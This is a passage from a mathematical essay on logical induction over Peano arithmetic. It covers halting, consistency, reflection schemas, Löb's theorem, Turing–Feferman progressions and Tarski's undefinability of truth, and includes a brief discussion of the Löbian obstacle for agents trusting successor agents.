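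Limiting the length of the proof removes the discrepancy. The sentence "PA proves 1 + 1 = 3 in at most 10^100 characters" is false, and its limit probability is 0.

### Predicting whether programs halt

The sentence "this program halts" is Σ1, so a logical inductor can be right in the limit about every program that halts, but not about every program that runs forever. Garrabrant and colleagues prove results about how early it gets the answer right. Suppose a fast method writes out a sequence of programs, all of which halt. The probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth program halting then approaches 1 as n grows. Only the method of writing out the programs has to be fast, and the programs can run for any finite time. If PA instead proves of each program that it never halts, the probability approaches 0. An algorithm that gave every program probability 1 would satisfy the first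 result but not the second.

Some programs never halt, although PA cannot prove this. One example is a machine that searches PA's proofs for a proof of 0 = 1. Its limit probability of halting is p, which is above 0. But Garrabrant and colleagues show that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability on day n that the machine halts within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows. This follows from provability induction, because PA refutes every sentence of the form "the machine halts within f(n) steps" and a program can write these sentences down quickly. PA can refute each one by computing f(n) and following the machine for that many steps. The sentences are quick to write because they contain a description of f rather than the number f(n).

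The inductor can thus keep a fixed probability that the machine will halt while assigning a low probability to its halting within any given computable time limit. Garrabrant and colleagues place such machines in the "don't hold your breath" category, which also includes some machines that do eventually halt. The result gives no way to tell those machines from the ones that never halt.

### Consistency up to a given length

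By the same reasoning, if PA is consistent, then for every computable function f, the probability on day n that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows.

This is true even of the inductor whose limit probability for Con(PA) is 0.01. With f(n) = 10^n, on a late enough day n, that inductor is almost certain that PA has no contradiction of up to 10^n symbols, and about 99% confident that PA has a contradiction. The two beliefs are compatible because nearly all of the 99% is on contradictions with more than 10^n symbols. A faster-growing f gives the same result. Becoming confident that PA is consistent up to any length one can compute therefore doesn't force the probability of Con(PA) to rise.

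An inductor over PA reaches similar conclusions about stronger theories. The sentence "ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" is about finitely many strings, each of which can be checked in PA. If ZFC is consistent, PA therefore proves the sentence for every n, and the probability the inductor assigns to it on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that these results are not impressive by themselves, because an algorithm could achieve them by assuming that every theory is consistent until a contradiction turns up. But such an algorithm might treat an inconsistent theory as consistent for a very long time. If a fast method lists inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's probability on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1, even if the shortest contradiction in that theory is far too long for the deductive process to have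 reached.

They also accept that the results on finite lengths concern particular searches for a contradiction rather than the consistency of PA in general. Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, thinks consistency originally meant the list of particular cases. David Hilbert, who first called for consistency proofs, understood a general statement about numbers as a claim about any numeral (0, 0′, 0″ and so on) that somebody might present. On this reading, PA is consistent if 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, nor is 0′, nor is 0″, and so on. PA proves every sentence on this list. Con(PA) replaces the list with one sentence about every x, which in a nonstandard model also covers the extra elements, so Artemov regards it as stronger. He also describes a program that takes n and writes a PA proof of the nth sentence, along with a proof in PA that the program always works,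 and he counts this as PA proving its own consistency.

If he is right about the meaning, a logical inductor over PA assigns probability 1 in the limit to every part of PA's consistency, and its uncertainty about Con(PA) concerns something else. But the list and the single sentence can differ in truth value only in nonstandard models. Con(PA) is true in N exactly when every sentence on the list is, so a person who uses Con(PA) to talk about N claims nothing beyond the list.

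A proof of the list can also give very little reassurance. A program can take n and check whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the program writes out the calculation that shows this. If it does, the program extends that proof into a proof of the required sentence, because everything follows from 0 = 1. PA can verify that this program always works, but an inconsistent theory would have such a program too. Artemov anticipates this kind of objection and answers that the reassurance has to come from an ordinary mathematical argument that PA is consistent, and that formalizing the argument in PA only confirms that it uses no principles from outside PA.

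### Relying on proofs in set theory

An inductor over PA can also use proofs from outside PA. ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, often has much shorter proofs of arithmetic sentences than PA does. An argument from July 2018 shows that if ZF is consistent, an inductor over PA comes to treat ZF proofs of bounded sentences as very strong evidence.

If ZF is consistent, PA proves every bounded sentence that ZF proves. This is because PA proves or refutes every bounded sentence, and ZF proves everything that PA proves. If PA refuted a bounded sentence that ZF proves, ZF would refute it too and be inconsistent.

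A program can take a number n and spend n steps going through strings of symbols in order of length, checking whether each is a ZF proof of a bounded sentence. It then outputs a sentence φn, which is the one whose proof it found most recently, or "0 = 0" if it found none. The program is fast, and every φn is a theorem of PA, so provability induction implies that Pn(φn) approaches 1. Another theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, on the persistence of knowledge, ensures that for large n the price of φn also stays close to 1 after day n.

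The program takes a long time to reach most proofs. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are 20^m strings of length m, so it finds a proof with m symbols around day n = 20^m. In general, the delay is about exp(m) days. The ZF proof helps only if the deductive process takes even longer to find a proof in PA.

Gödel's method produces a self-referential sentence with the meaning "PA cannot prove this sentence in fewer than 1,000,000 symbols". Only finitely many strings are that short, so a finite check settles it. If the sentence were false, PA would have a short proof of it and would therefore prove a false bounded sentence, which is impossible if PA is consistent. So the sentence is true, and PA proves it, but only with a proof of at least 1,000,000 symbols. ZF proves that PA is consistent, so it can prove the sentence with far fewer symbols by formalizing this argument.

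Suppose the ZF proof has 10,000 symbols. The program reaches it on about day 20^10,000, or 10^13,010. If the deductive process lists all theorems with proofs of up to n characters on day n, the PA proof may well appear earlier. But if we replace 1,000,000 by exp(exp(exp(3))), rounded to a whole number, the shortest PA proof has at least that many symbols, a number with more than 200 million digits. The ZF proof hardly grows, because it only has to name the number. For exp(exp(exp(n))), its length grows roughly like log(n). The program therefore finds these ZF proofs long before the deductive process finds the PA proofs. Since provability induction holds only from some unknown day on, the inductor might still miss finitely many of these sentences.

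Bounded sentences cover many practical uses of mathematics. The sentence "For all x and y, x + y = y + x" is not bounded, but anyone who applies it has a particular x and y in mind, and the corresponding sentence about those two numbers is bounded.

The argument also works for Σ1 sentences if ZF has no false Σ1 theorems, since PA proves all the true ones. It fails for Π1 sentences. ZF proves Con(PA), but PA doesn't, so the limit probability of Con(PA) stays below 1.

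One objection is that the argument assumes ZF is consistent, so it wouldn't persuade someone who believes only in PA. The reply was that the inductor doesn't have to know which theories are consistent, because it eventually believes the bounded sentences proved by any theory that is. This correctly describes the inductor. If ZF were inconsistent, the program would eventually output false sentences, and a trader that kept relying on it would lose money. But the objector still has no way to know whether this will happen. From PA alone, one can conclude only that the inductor will come to rely on ZF if ZF is consistent.

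The theory that supplies the proofs doesn't have to be sound. If PA is consistent, an inductor over PA also comes to rely on proofs of bounded sentences in PA + not Con(PA).

### Logical and mathematical uncertainty

In June 2018 Alex Mennen proposed a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty about mathematics. Mennen reserves the term "logical uncertainty" for cases where a person knows a procedure that would settle a question but lacks the time or computing power to carry it out. The person knows that either a proof or a refutation exists, but not which. Examples include whether a certain large number is the product of exactly two primes, and what the first digit of Graham's number is. Graham's number comes from a problem in combinatorics and is far too large to write out in digits.

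For other questions, such as the twin prime conjecture, nobody knows a procedure that is sure to give an answer. Mennen calls uncertainty about these questions "mathematical uncertainty", because it concerns what is true rather than what is provable. Levine uses "logical uncertainty" more broadly, for any statement that an agent has not yet proved or disproved, so the term covers both kinds of question.

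The distinction matters because ordinary probability theory fails in different ways in the two cases. It leaves no room for doubt about the first digit of Graham's number or a digit of π. It does allow doubt about twin primes, which one could study using the inductor's limit distribution. But mathematicians get much of their evidence for such conjectures by checking examples. Each example already has probability 1 or 0 in the limit distribution, so checking it cannot change any probabilities.

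Mennen argues that logical inductors are promising mainly for logical uncertainty, because most of their proven advantages concern sentences that the base theory decides. The theorems support this. Provability induction covers theorems and refutable sentences, and the 10% result for the digits of π belongs to a family of results that Garrabrant and colleagues state only for sequences of decidable sentences. For a single independent sentence, a designer can choose any limit strictly between 0 and 1. Coherence still constrains the limits of related sentences, so the criterion also helps with mathematical uncertainty, but much less.

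Σ1 sentences are a borderline case. Uncertainty about whether one is true is also uncertainty about whether a proof exists, which suggests that it is logical uncertainty. But a false Σ1 sentence may have no refutation, so nobody can count on ever getting an answer. Mennen therefore restricts logical uncertainty to resolvable sentences, which are known in advance to be provable or refutable, such as a claim about the output of a program that is known to halt.

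### Prices for resolvable sentences only

Mennen suggests a corresponding change to logical induction, in which the market for a sentence opens only after the deductive process has proved that the sentence is resolvable. A sentence about a program's output would get a price once PA had proved that the program halts, but Con(PA) would never get one.

This restriction doesn't improve the inductor's predictions by itself, but Mennen hopes it could make better methods possible. The results about logical inductors hold only eventually, with no computable bound on how long they take, so they are of no practical use. No method that covers every sentence can avoid this, because no program can separate PA's theorems from the sentences PA refutes. Resolvable sentences don't present this obstacle, because a search for a proof or a refutation is certain to end. A method with useful guarantees could therefore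 exist for them, but Mennen doesn't supply one.

He also argues that only resolvable sentences matter in practice. An eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted message usually has a procedure for decoding it, such as trying every key, but not the computing power to finish. The usual axioms may not settle whether any efficient algorithm can break the code as the keys get longer and longer. In practice, though, the code's designer only needs to know whether an algorithm below a certain size can break keys of the length people actually use, which an extremely long computation could determine. Mennen extends the point to the physical world. Physics appears to be computable, so when people cannot predict an event because they lack mathematical knowledge, some computation would supply it.

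A commenter replied that general facts help with particular calculations. Suppose a program counts, one at a time, the ways to arrange 100 objects in a row, and we want to know the first digit of the result. The count would never finish in practice. But n objects have n! arrangements, and a computer can calculate almost immediately that the first digit of 100! is 9. Anyone who ignores general facts because they can't be resolved in advance would lose to someone who uses them.

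Mennen answered that the claim can be settled for any particular n by listing the arrangements and counting them. A logical inductor can benefit from the general sentence without having a price for it. The sentences "1 object has 1! arrangements", "2 objects have 2! arrangements" and so on form an easily generated sequence of theorems, so the inductor's price for the nth one on day n approaches 1. A trader can also use the formula in its calculations without trading shares in the general sentence.

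The harder question is how someone would find good rules for traders to use. Mennen grants that this might require thinking about how likely a general statement is to be true. But he doubts that the resulting belief has to be a probability, because no one could settle a bet on the statement without a procedure for checking it.

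## How soundness beliefs turn probability of proof into probability of truth

If a logical inductor over PA gives "PA proves the twin prime conjecture" a probability of 0.70, it doesn't follow that the conjecture itself is at least 70% likely to be true. For some sentences, one of these probabilities is high and the other is low.

Let Con(PA) be the sentence expressing that PA is consistent. PA can formalize the second incompleteness theorem, so it proves that "PA proves Con(PA)" is equivalent to "not Con(PA)". An inductor whose limit probability for Con(PA) is 0.01 therefore gives a limit probability of 0.99 both to PA proving Con(PA) and to Con(PA) being false.

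This inductor lacks a soundness belief, which is the belief that whatever a theory proves is true in the intended structure. Let T be PA or any consistent theory that contains PA and has mechanically recognisable axioms, and let Prov(φ) mean that T proves φ. For a particular φ, the belief is the arithmetic sentence "if T proves φ, then φ". The reflection schema for T is the list of these sentences for every φ, and each sentence is an instance of the schema.

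### Bounds on the probability of φ

If T proves φ and the instance for φ is true, then φ is true. The probability of φ is therefore at least the probability that both conditions hold. Two claims with probabilities a and b are both true with probability at least a + b − 1, so

P(φ) ≥ P(Prov(φ)) + P(instance for φ) − 1.

The same reasoning applied to "not φ" gives a lower bound on P(not φ), and hence an upper bound on P(φ):

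P(φ) ≤ 2 − P(Prov(not φ)) − P(instance for not φ).

Suppose the inductor assigns probability 0.70 to "T proves φ", 0.10 to "T proves not φ", and 0.99 to each instance of the soundness schema "if T proves ψ, then ψ". Then P(φ) is at least 0.70 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.69 and at most 2 − 0.10 − 0.99 = 0.91.

Most of the gap between 0.69 and 0.91 comes from the possibility that T proves neither φ nor "not φ". The soundness instance for 0 = 1 is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to Con(T). So Con(T) has probability 0.99, and T proves both φ and "not φ" with probability 0.01. It proves at least one of them with probability 0.70 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.79, and neither with probability 0.21. If it proves neither, a soundness belief doesn't help, because there is no theorem to apply it to. Doubt about soundness accounts for the other 0.01 of the gap.

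The bounds assume coherent probabilities, so they hold exactly only in the limit. On a particular day, φ might cost 0.60 while Prov(φ) costs 0.70 and the instance costs 0.99. A trader could then buy a share of φ and sell one share of each of the others, receiving 1.09 net. In every plausible world, the two shares it sold are worth at most 1 more than the share it bought, so it gains at least 0.09. The criterion doesn't allow gaps of a fixed size to keep appearing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version, affine coherence, which implies that if a fast program writes out sentences φ1, φ2, φ3, ..., the prices on day n satisfy both bounds for φn up to an error that shrinks to 0.

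The approximate bounds are the useful ones in practice. Because Prov(φ) is a Σ1 sentence, if its probability converges to 0.70, then T does not prove φ and all of that probability is on nonstandard "proofs". On an early day, a probability of 0.70 can also reflect the possibility that φ has an actual proof.

### How much soundness each kind of sentence needs

A consistent theory T that contains PA has no false Π1 theorems. PA can formalize the argument for this, so Con(T) implies "if T proves φ, then φ" for every Π1 sentence φ, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Each of these implications is therefore at least as probable as Con(T).

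The bounds above can also be tightened for Goldbach's conjecture, because T refutes the conjecture if it is false. The probability that it is false is therefore at most the 0.10 given to "T proves not φ", so the conjecture has a probability of at least 0.90, without any belief about soundness. The upper bound of 0.91 still relies on the soundness instance for "not φ", which is a Σ1 sentence.

T is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true. Consistency does not guarantee this. For example, PA + not Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, but its extra axiom is a false Σ1 sentence. Σ1-soundness also guarantees that every Π2 sentence T proves is true. If T proves the twin prime conjecture, then for each particular m it proves the Σ1 sentence "there is a pair of twin primes above m". All of these sentences are true by Σ1-soundness, so the conjecture is true.

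The upper bound for the twin prime conjecture requires more than Σ1-soundness. The conjecture's negation is "for some m, there is no pair of twin primes above m", which is a Σ2 sentence (one of the form "for some m, every n has F"), and a Σ1-sound theory can prove false Σ2 sentences. An example is PA plus the false axiom "PA is not Σ1-sound", which can be written as a Σ2 sentence. This theory is Σ1-sound if PA is sound. If it proved a false Σ1 sentence σ, then PA + not σ would prove that PA is Σ1-sound. Together with not σ, this implies that PA does not prove σ, or equivalently that PA + not σ is consistent. So PA + not σ would prove its own consistency. The second incompleteness theorem rules this out, because PA + not σ has only true axioms and is therefore consistent.

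The same construction works at every higher level.

| Sentences that T proves | Soundness that guarantees their truth |
|---|---|
| Π1 | Consistency |
| Σ1 and Π2 | Σ1-soundness |
| Σ2 and Π3 | Σ2-soundness |
| Σk and Πk+1 | Σk-soundness |

A single sentence of arithmetic can express each row, but no single sentence expresses all of them together.

### Löb's theorem

If T proved every instance of "if T proves φ, then φ", an inductor over T would become certain of them all. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves almost none of the useful instances, because it proves an instance only when it also proves φ.

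Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that Löb's theorem is essentially the second incompleteness theorem applied to T + not φ. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Then T + not φ proves that T does not prove φ. T fails to prove φ exactly when T + not φ is consistent, since a contradiction in T + not φ would give a proof of φ in T. So T + not φ proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, it is inconsistent, so T proves φ.

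By non-dogmatism, an inductor over T therefore gives the instance for φ a limit probability below 1 whenever T does not prove φ. When T does prove φ, the instance and φ both have limit probability 1, so the instance is no longer needed.

This applies even to obviously false sentences. The instance "if PA proves 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3" is equivalent to Con(PA), so a designer can give it a limit of 0.99 but not 1.

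Löb's theorem depends on placing no limit on the length of the proof. For any sentence φ and any number n, T proves

"if T proves φ in at most n characters, then φ".

For any sentence φ and number n, T proves the conditional "if T has a proof of φ of at most n characters, then φ." If such a proof exists, T proves φ, and the conditional follows. If not, checking every string of up to n characters gives a proof in T that none exists, and the conditional again follows. By provability induction, an inductor over T comes to believe an easily generated sequence of these conditionals long before it could do the checking. Its belief in them is not evidence that T is sound, because the argument also works for PA + not Con(PA), which is unsound.

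### Adding the reflection schema

T does not prove the instances, so a designer who wants an inductor to be certain of them has to add them as axioms. Let T1 be T plus its whole reflection schema. If T is sound, each new axiom is true in N, so T1 is also sound.

An inductor over T1 gives every instance for T a limit probability of 1. The bounds become

P(Prov(φ)) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − P(Prov(not φ)).

If the inductor assigns 0.70 to "T proves φ" and 0.10 to "T proves ¬φ", as before, P(φ) now lies between 0.70 and 0.90. The width of this interval, 0.20, is the probability that T proves neither. The inductor also becomes certain of Con(T), and therefore of sentences such as "T does not prove 1 + 1 = 3".

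Conditioning can turn an inductor over T into an inductor over T1. Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning the day-n prices on the first n sentences of an easily generated list produces an inductor over T with the whole list added, provided this theory is consistent. The instances of the reflection schema form such a list, and the original inductor doesn't need to start out confident of them.

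But Löb's theorem also applies to T1, so the inductor over T1 gives "if T1 proves φ, then φ" a limit below 1 for any φ that T1 does not prove. Con(T1) has a limit below 1 for the same reason. The designer can add the reflection schema for T1 to get a theory T2, but T2 has the same problem, and so on.

### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

A designer can continue after infinitely many steps by combining T, T1, T2 and so on into one theory, Tω. Adding the reflection schema for Tω gives Tω+1, and the process continues. The numbers that index these stages are called ordinals, and ω is the first ordinal after all the finite numbers. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing investigated how many truths such a progression can prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions*, if T's axioms are true, all the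 theories in a properly constructed progression are true as well.

Adding the reflection schema for Tω requires a formula that expresses "Tω proves φ", which in turn requires a program that lists Tω's axioms. This program depends on a computable description of the order of the stages. An ordinal has many such descriptions, and the choice among them can affect what the resulting theory proves.

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence, there is a description of ω + 1 along which the progression from PA proves that sentence. He conjectured that descriptions of other ordinals would do the same for every true sentence of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted this conjecture in 1962, but showed that it holds if the progression uses a stronger schema called uniform reflection. For each formula φ(x), uniform reflection adds the axiom "for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)". *Reducing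 ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains the main idea of his proof, which is that iterating uniform reflection along a carefully chosen description imitates an infinite rule of inference that derives "every n has F" from separate proofs for 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The progressions can be short. Pakhomov and colleagues allow a wider class of descriptions than Turing and Feferman did, and prove that ω + 1 is enough for every true Π3 sentence. So if the twin prime conjecture is true, iterated uniform reflection proves it along some description of ω + 1.

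Whether trusting PA, then trusting that trust, and so on, leads to every truth of arithmetic depends largely on how the theories are described. A one-step example shows how. Let φ be Goldbach's conjecture, and let T* be the theory whose axioms a program lists as follows. At step k, the program checks every even number from 4 to k. If each is the sum of two primes, it outputs the kth axiom of PA. Otherwise it outputs 0 = 1.

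If Goldbach's conjecture is true, T* has exactly the axioms of PA, so "T* is consistent" is true as long as PA is consistent. PA + "T* is consistent" proves Goldbach's conjecture, because a counterexample would put 0 = 1 among the axioms of T*. But nobody can know that T* is PA without knowing that the conjecture is true, so this doesn't give a proof of the conjecture from the consistency of PA.

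This does not help a logical inductor over PA. PA proves that "T* is consistent" is equivalent to "Goldbach's conjecture is true and PA is consistent", so the inductor gives both the same probability in the limit. An inductor that gives Con(PA) a probability of 0.99 may still give "T* is consistent" a probability of 0.30.

Turing put a condition of this kind into the description of ω rather than into the axioms of PA. Feferman's proof uses more complicated conditions of the same kind. Pakhomov and colleagues explain that these definitions are designed so that one can recognise the theory they describe only if one already knows that φ is true. In *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, Welch calls Turing's results equivocal and suggests that Turing may have found them disappointing.

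Feferman showed that one description can be fixed in advance for each computable ordinal so that the whole progression proves every truth of arithmetic. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that identifying such a choice is harder than identifying the truths themselves. It also notes that Feferman stressed how little his results therefore help anyone to know those truths. Other choices leave some truths unproved. *Progressions of theories*, a message on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, says that these incompleteness results hold however the theories' axioms are defined, whereas the completeness results depend on artificial definitions.

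To build an inductor, a designer has to choose one description and stop at some stage. If PA is sound and the description is a proper one, the resulting theory is consistent and a program can list its axioms, so some true Π1 sentences remain unproved. An inductor over this theory assigns limit probability 1 to more truths than an inductor over PA, but it still gives the unproved ones limit probabilities below 1. Pakhomov and colleagues note that for the standard descriptions of ordinals, which contain no hidden conditions, the number of iterations measures a theory's strength.

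### Does soundness belong in the axioms?

The online post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that looking for soundness inside a formal theory is a mistake. It responds to a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised in 2013 about an agent A that builds another agent, B. B acts only after proving, in a logic L, that its action will achieve A's goal. A doesn't know in advance what B will prove, so it would like to prove in L that whatever B proves is true, but Löb's theorem rules this out.

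The post replies that symbols have no meaning until something assigns them one. It calls this assignment a semantic map and treats soundness as a property of the map and the inference rules together. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can follow its own rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about the game. L cannot guarantee that the map is right, so every agent that applies L to the world has to rely on an unproved belief that the map is right. Once A holds this belief, the post argues, it can accept any proof in L, whether it comes from A or B.

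Adding the belief "L is sound" to L as axioms produces a sound theory if L is sound, as with T1 above. The post claims that the new theory would be inconsistent, but a commenter pointed out that this is wrong. A contradiction arises only if the new axioms also assert the soundness of the new theory itself. If a theory U contains "if U proves φ, then φ" for every φ, then by Löb's theorem U proves every φ, including 0 = 1.

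The commenter also doubted that the proposal solves the original problem. An agent that believes L is sound can trust proofs in L, but it relies on more than L to do so, so it can't trust, on the same grounds, another agent that relies on everything it relies on. The post's author answered that such trust is unnecessary as long as A and B accept only proofs in L, and that any reasonable definition of trust should allow an agent to trust itself. The commenter later conceded that they had insisted too rigidly on a definition that creates the obstacle. But the post's author never described an agent that decides by a different procedure, so the proposal redefines trust without showing how to build an agent that has it.

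A theory's soundness depends on how it is interpreted. For example, if PA is consistent, PA + not Con(PA) is unsound as a description of N but sound as a description of its own nonstandard models.

Its reflection schema, however, fails in all of these structures. In N, "this theory proves not Con(PA)" is true, but "not Con(PA)" is false. In the nonstandard models, "this theory proves 0 = 1" is true, but 0 = 1 is false. Reinterpreting the symbols changes both which sentences are true and what counts as a proof. The schema expresses soundness in N when its numbers are the ordinary ones, but it does not express soundness in every structure.

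The same difficulty affects the inductor over T1. Its probability for each instance of "if T proves φ, then φ" converges to 1, but both Prov(φ) and φ are sentences of arithmetic, and T1 has nonstandard models just as T does. The commenter on *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* observed that a logical inductor's calculations are the same whether or not anyone takes PA to be about the standard model, and this is also true for T1. If T is sound, a designer can even build an inductor over T1 whose limit probability is 1 for each of those instances but only 0.01 for Con(T1), the statement that T and the instances together are consistent.

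The step from Prov(φ) to φ therefore gives φ a probability equal to the total probability of the models of T1 in which φ is true. If φ is the twin prime conjecture, each of those models has a pair of twin primes above every element. But all the pairs above some ordinary number may consist of extra elements, and then the conjecture is false in N.

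## Why soundness can be stated for a finite structure but not for the natural numbers

The reflection schema uses infinitely many axioms to express the soundness of one theory. For a finite structure, a single sentence is enough, and PA can prove it. One example is arithmetic modulo 5, whose elements are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. We add and multiply as usual, then keep the remainder after division by 5. Here 3 × 4 = 2, because 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

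An inverse of x is an element y with x × y = 1. Every nonzero element has one:

| Element | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

In arithmetic modulo 6, the multiples of 2 are 0, 2 and 4. None of them is 1, so 2 has no multiplicative inverse, and "every nonzero element has a multiplicative inverse" is false there.

A program can settle any sentence about arithmetic modulo 5 by checking cases. As with bounded quantifiers, "for every x" becomes five claims joined by "and", and "there is an x" becomes five claims joined by "or". The sentence about inverses, "for every x there is a y such that x = 0 or x × y = 1", gives 25 cases. A sentence with k quantifiers gives at most 5^k cases, each of which the program can check with the tables for + and ×. Let True5(s) be the formula of arithmetic for "this program outputs 'true' when given the sentence with code s".

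The field axioms are the usual laws of algebra, including the law that every nonzero element has an inverse. Their soundness for arithmetic modulo 5 is the sentence

for every s, if the field axioms prove s, then True5(s).

PA proves this by induction on the length of proofs. The tables show that each field axiom is true modulo 5. PA can also show, from the way the program works, that each rule of inference leads only from truths to truths. So every line of every proof from the field axioms is true modulo 5. Since 0 = 1 is false modulo 5, PA also proves that the field axioms are consistent. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because PA is proving the soundness of a much weaker theory, not its own.

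An inductor over PA therefore assigns a limiting probability of 1 to the soundness sentence for arithmetic modulo 5, and 0 to the corresponding sentence for arithmetic modulo 6. It can also learn an infinite family of these facts early. The field axioms hold modulo every prime, and a fast program can write out the sentences "every theorem of the field axioms is true modulo the nth prime". By provability induction, the probability of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

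Axioms can describe a finite structure completely. For example, we can add to the field axioms that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 and that every element is 0, 1, 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 or 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Every model of this theory is a copy of arithmetic modulo 5, so none has nonstandard elements. A logical inductor over the theory assigns probabilities that converge to 1 for every sentence true modulo 5 and to 0 for every false one.

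### Tarski's theorem

For N, "every x has F" would become "F(0) and F(1) and F(2) and …", which never ends, so it is not a sentence and no program could finish checking it. But a formula can express some properties that no program can decide, such as "program x halts". So the failure of the case-by-case method does not rule out that some other formula of arithmetic defines truth in N.

Alfred Tarski published a proof in 1933 that no formula of arithmetic defines truth in the standard natural numbers. The proof applies formulas to their own codes. Gödel had found the result in 1930 and described it in a letter to John von Neumann the next year, but he never published it.

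Suppose that a formula True(x) holds of the code of a sentence exactly when that sentence is true in N. Take any formula A(x) with one free variable, and let a be its code. Replacing x with the numeral for a gives the sentence A(a). For example, if "x is even" had the code 1,000, this sentence would be "1,000 is even". A program can compute the code of A(a) from a, so arithmetic can express the relation between the two codes. Using True, we can then write the following formula.

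D(x): x is the code of a formula, and applying that formula to x gives a sentence whose code does not satisfy True.

D(x) has one free variable and a code, d. The sentence D(d) is true in N exactly when applying the formula with code d to d gives a sentence whose code does not satisfy True. That formula is D(x), and applying it to d gives D(d), so D(d) is true exactly when its own code does not satisfy True. By the assumption about True, D(d) is then true exactly when it is false. This is impossible, so no formula True satisfies the assumption.

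Hamkins and Yang (2013) point out in *Satisfaction is not absolute* that no model of arithmetic has a truth predicate definable in the language of arithmetic, so moving to another model of PA doesn't help.

No sentence consistent with PA implies the whole reflection schema without mentioning truth. Suppose PA + σ proves every instance of the schema for PA. One instance is "if PA proves not σ, then not σ". Since PA + σ proves σ, it also proves that PA does not prove "not σ", which amounts to the consistency of PA + σ. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + σ is then inconsistent.

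### Infinite structures whose truths a program can decide

The infinity of N only partly explains why its truths are undefinable. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a program can decide every sentence about N in a language with addition but no multiplication.

His method removes quantifiers one at a time. "There is a y with x = y + y" means that x is even, and "there is a y with x = y + y + 1" means that x + 1 is even. The sentence "every x is y + y or y + y + 1 for some y" therefore reduces to "for every x, x or x + 1 is even". Whether x or x + 1 is even depends only on the remainder when x is divided by 2, so checking 0 and 1 is enough. In general, once only the outermost quantifier is left, the truth value of the formula inside it eventually repeats as x grows, so a finite check can replace the infinite conjunction.

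Tarski found a procedure that decides every first-order sentence about the field of real numbers, even though the field has more elements than N and its language has both addition and multiplication. The procedure removes quantifiers step by step. For example, it can replace "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" with the equivalent "b² is at least 4c". Repeating such steps turns any sentence into a comparison of particular numbers.

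Tarski's undefinability proof doesn't apply to the natural numbers with addition alone or to the real field, because it needs a formula that relates the code a of a formula A to the code of A(a). In N, addition and multiplication together are enough to code lists of numbers as single numbers, and so to describe operations on formulas, but addition alone is not enough. In the real field, no formula defines the whole numbers. If one did, the decision procedure for the reals would also decide every sentence about N, which no procedure can do.

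A program can decide which sentences are true in N with addition alone, so PA can express the soundness of the usual axioms for addition in a single sentence, which it also proves. These axioms prove or refute every sentence in their language, so the probability that a logical inductor over them assigns to each true sentence converges to 1. The axioms have nonstandard models, but all their models satisfy the same sentences.

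### Partial truth predicates

With both addition and multiplication in the language, arithmetic can still define truth for limited classes of sentences. A program can determine whether a bounded sentence is true by checking cases, so some formula True0(s) expresses truth for bounded sentences. A Σ1 sentence "some n has F", where F is bounded, is true exactly when at least one of the sentences F(0), F(1), F(2), … is true, so its truth can be expressed as "for some n, True0 holds of the code of F(n)". Adding another quantifier gives a formula for Σ2 sentences, and so on.

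The diagonal argument doesn't rule these formulas out. Applied to the predicate for Σ1 truth, it gives a sentence that is true exactly when its code does not satisfy the predicate. The predicate holds only of codes of sentences of the form "some n has F", and this sentence does not have that form. So its code does not satisfy the predicate, and the sentence is true. This is not a contradiction, because the predicate has to agree with truth only for Σ1 sentences.

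The truth predicate for Σk sentences lets us state Σk-soundness as a single sentence: "for every Σk sentence s, if T proves s, then s is true". A designer can choose any k and add this sentence as an axiom. For any particular conjecture, some k is large enough to cover it. But the formula for Σ5 truth doesn't cover Σ6 sentences, and by Tarski's theorem, no single formula covers every k.

With these predicates, an inductor over PA can also learn more about PA's consistency than it can from the results on proofs of limited length. For each n, PA proves that its own first n axioms are consistent. One can rearrange any proof from those axioms so that it contains no formula more complicated than the axioms and the conclusion. One partial truth predicate covers all the formulas in such a proof, and PA can use it to show by induction that every line is true, so the conclusion cannot be 0 = 1.

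Provability induction implies that the probability an inductor assigns on day n to the consistency of PA's first n axioms approaches 1, where consistency rules out contradictions of any length. This holds even if the inductor's probability for Con(PA) converges to 0.01. In a model of PA where some element codes a proof of 0 = 1, that "proof" must use an axiom whose position in the list of axioms is a nonstandard number.

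### Adding a truth predicate to the language

Another option is to add a new symbol Tr to the language, with axioms that make it behave like truth for sentences of arithmetic. Tr does not apply to sentences that contain it. The sentence D(d) for Tr is one of these, so Tarski's proof gives no contradiction.

The obvious axioms for a truth predicate Tr are "Tr(φ) if and only if φ", one for each sentence φ of arithmetic. Adding them to PA doesn't prove any new sentences of arithmetic. A proof uses only finitely many of them, say for φ1 to φk, so we can turn it into an ordinary proof in PA by replacing Tr(x) throughout with "x is the code of φ1 and φ1 holds, or …, or x is the code of φk and φk holds". So if PA does not prove Con(PA), neither does PA with these axioms.

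Tarski's definition of truth suggests stronger axioms, which Hamkins and Yang set out as four conditions:

- An equation satisfies Tr exactly when its two sides have the same value.
- "φ and ψ" satisfies Tr exactly when φ and ψ both do.
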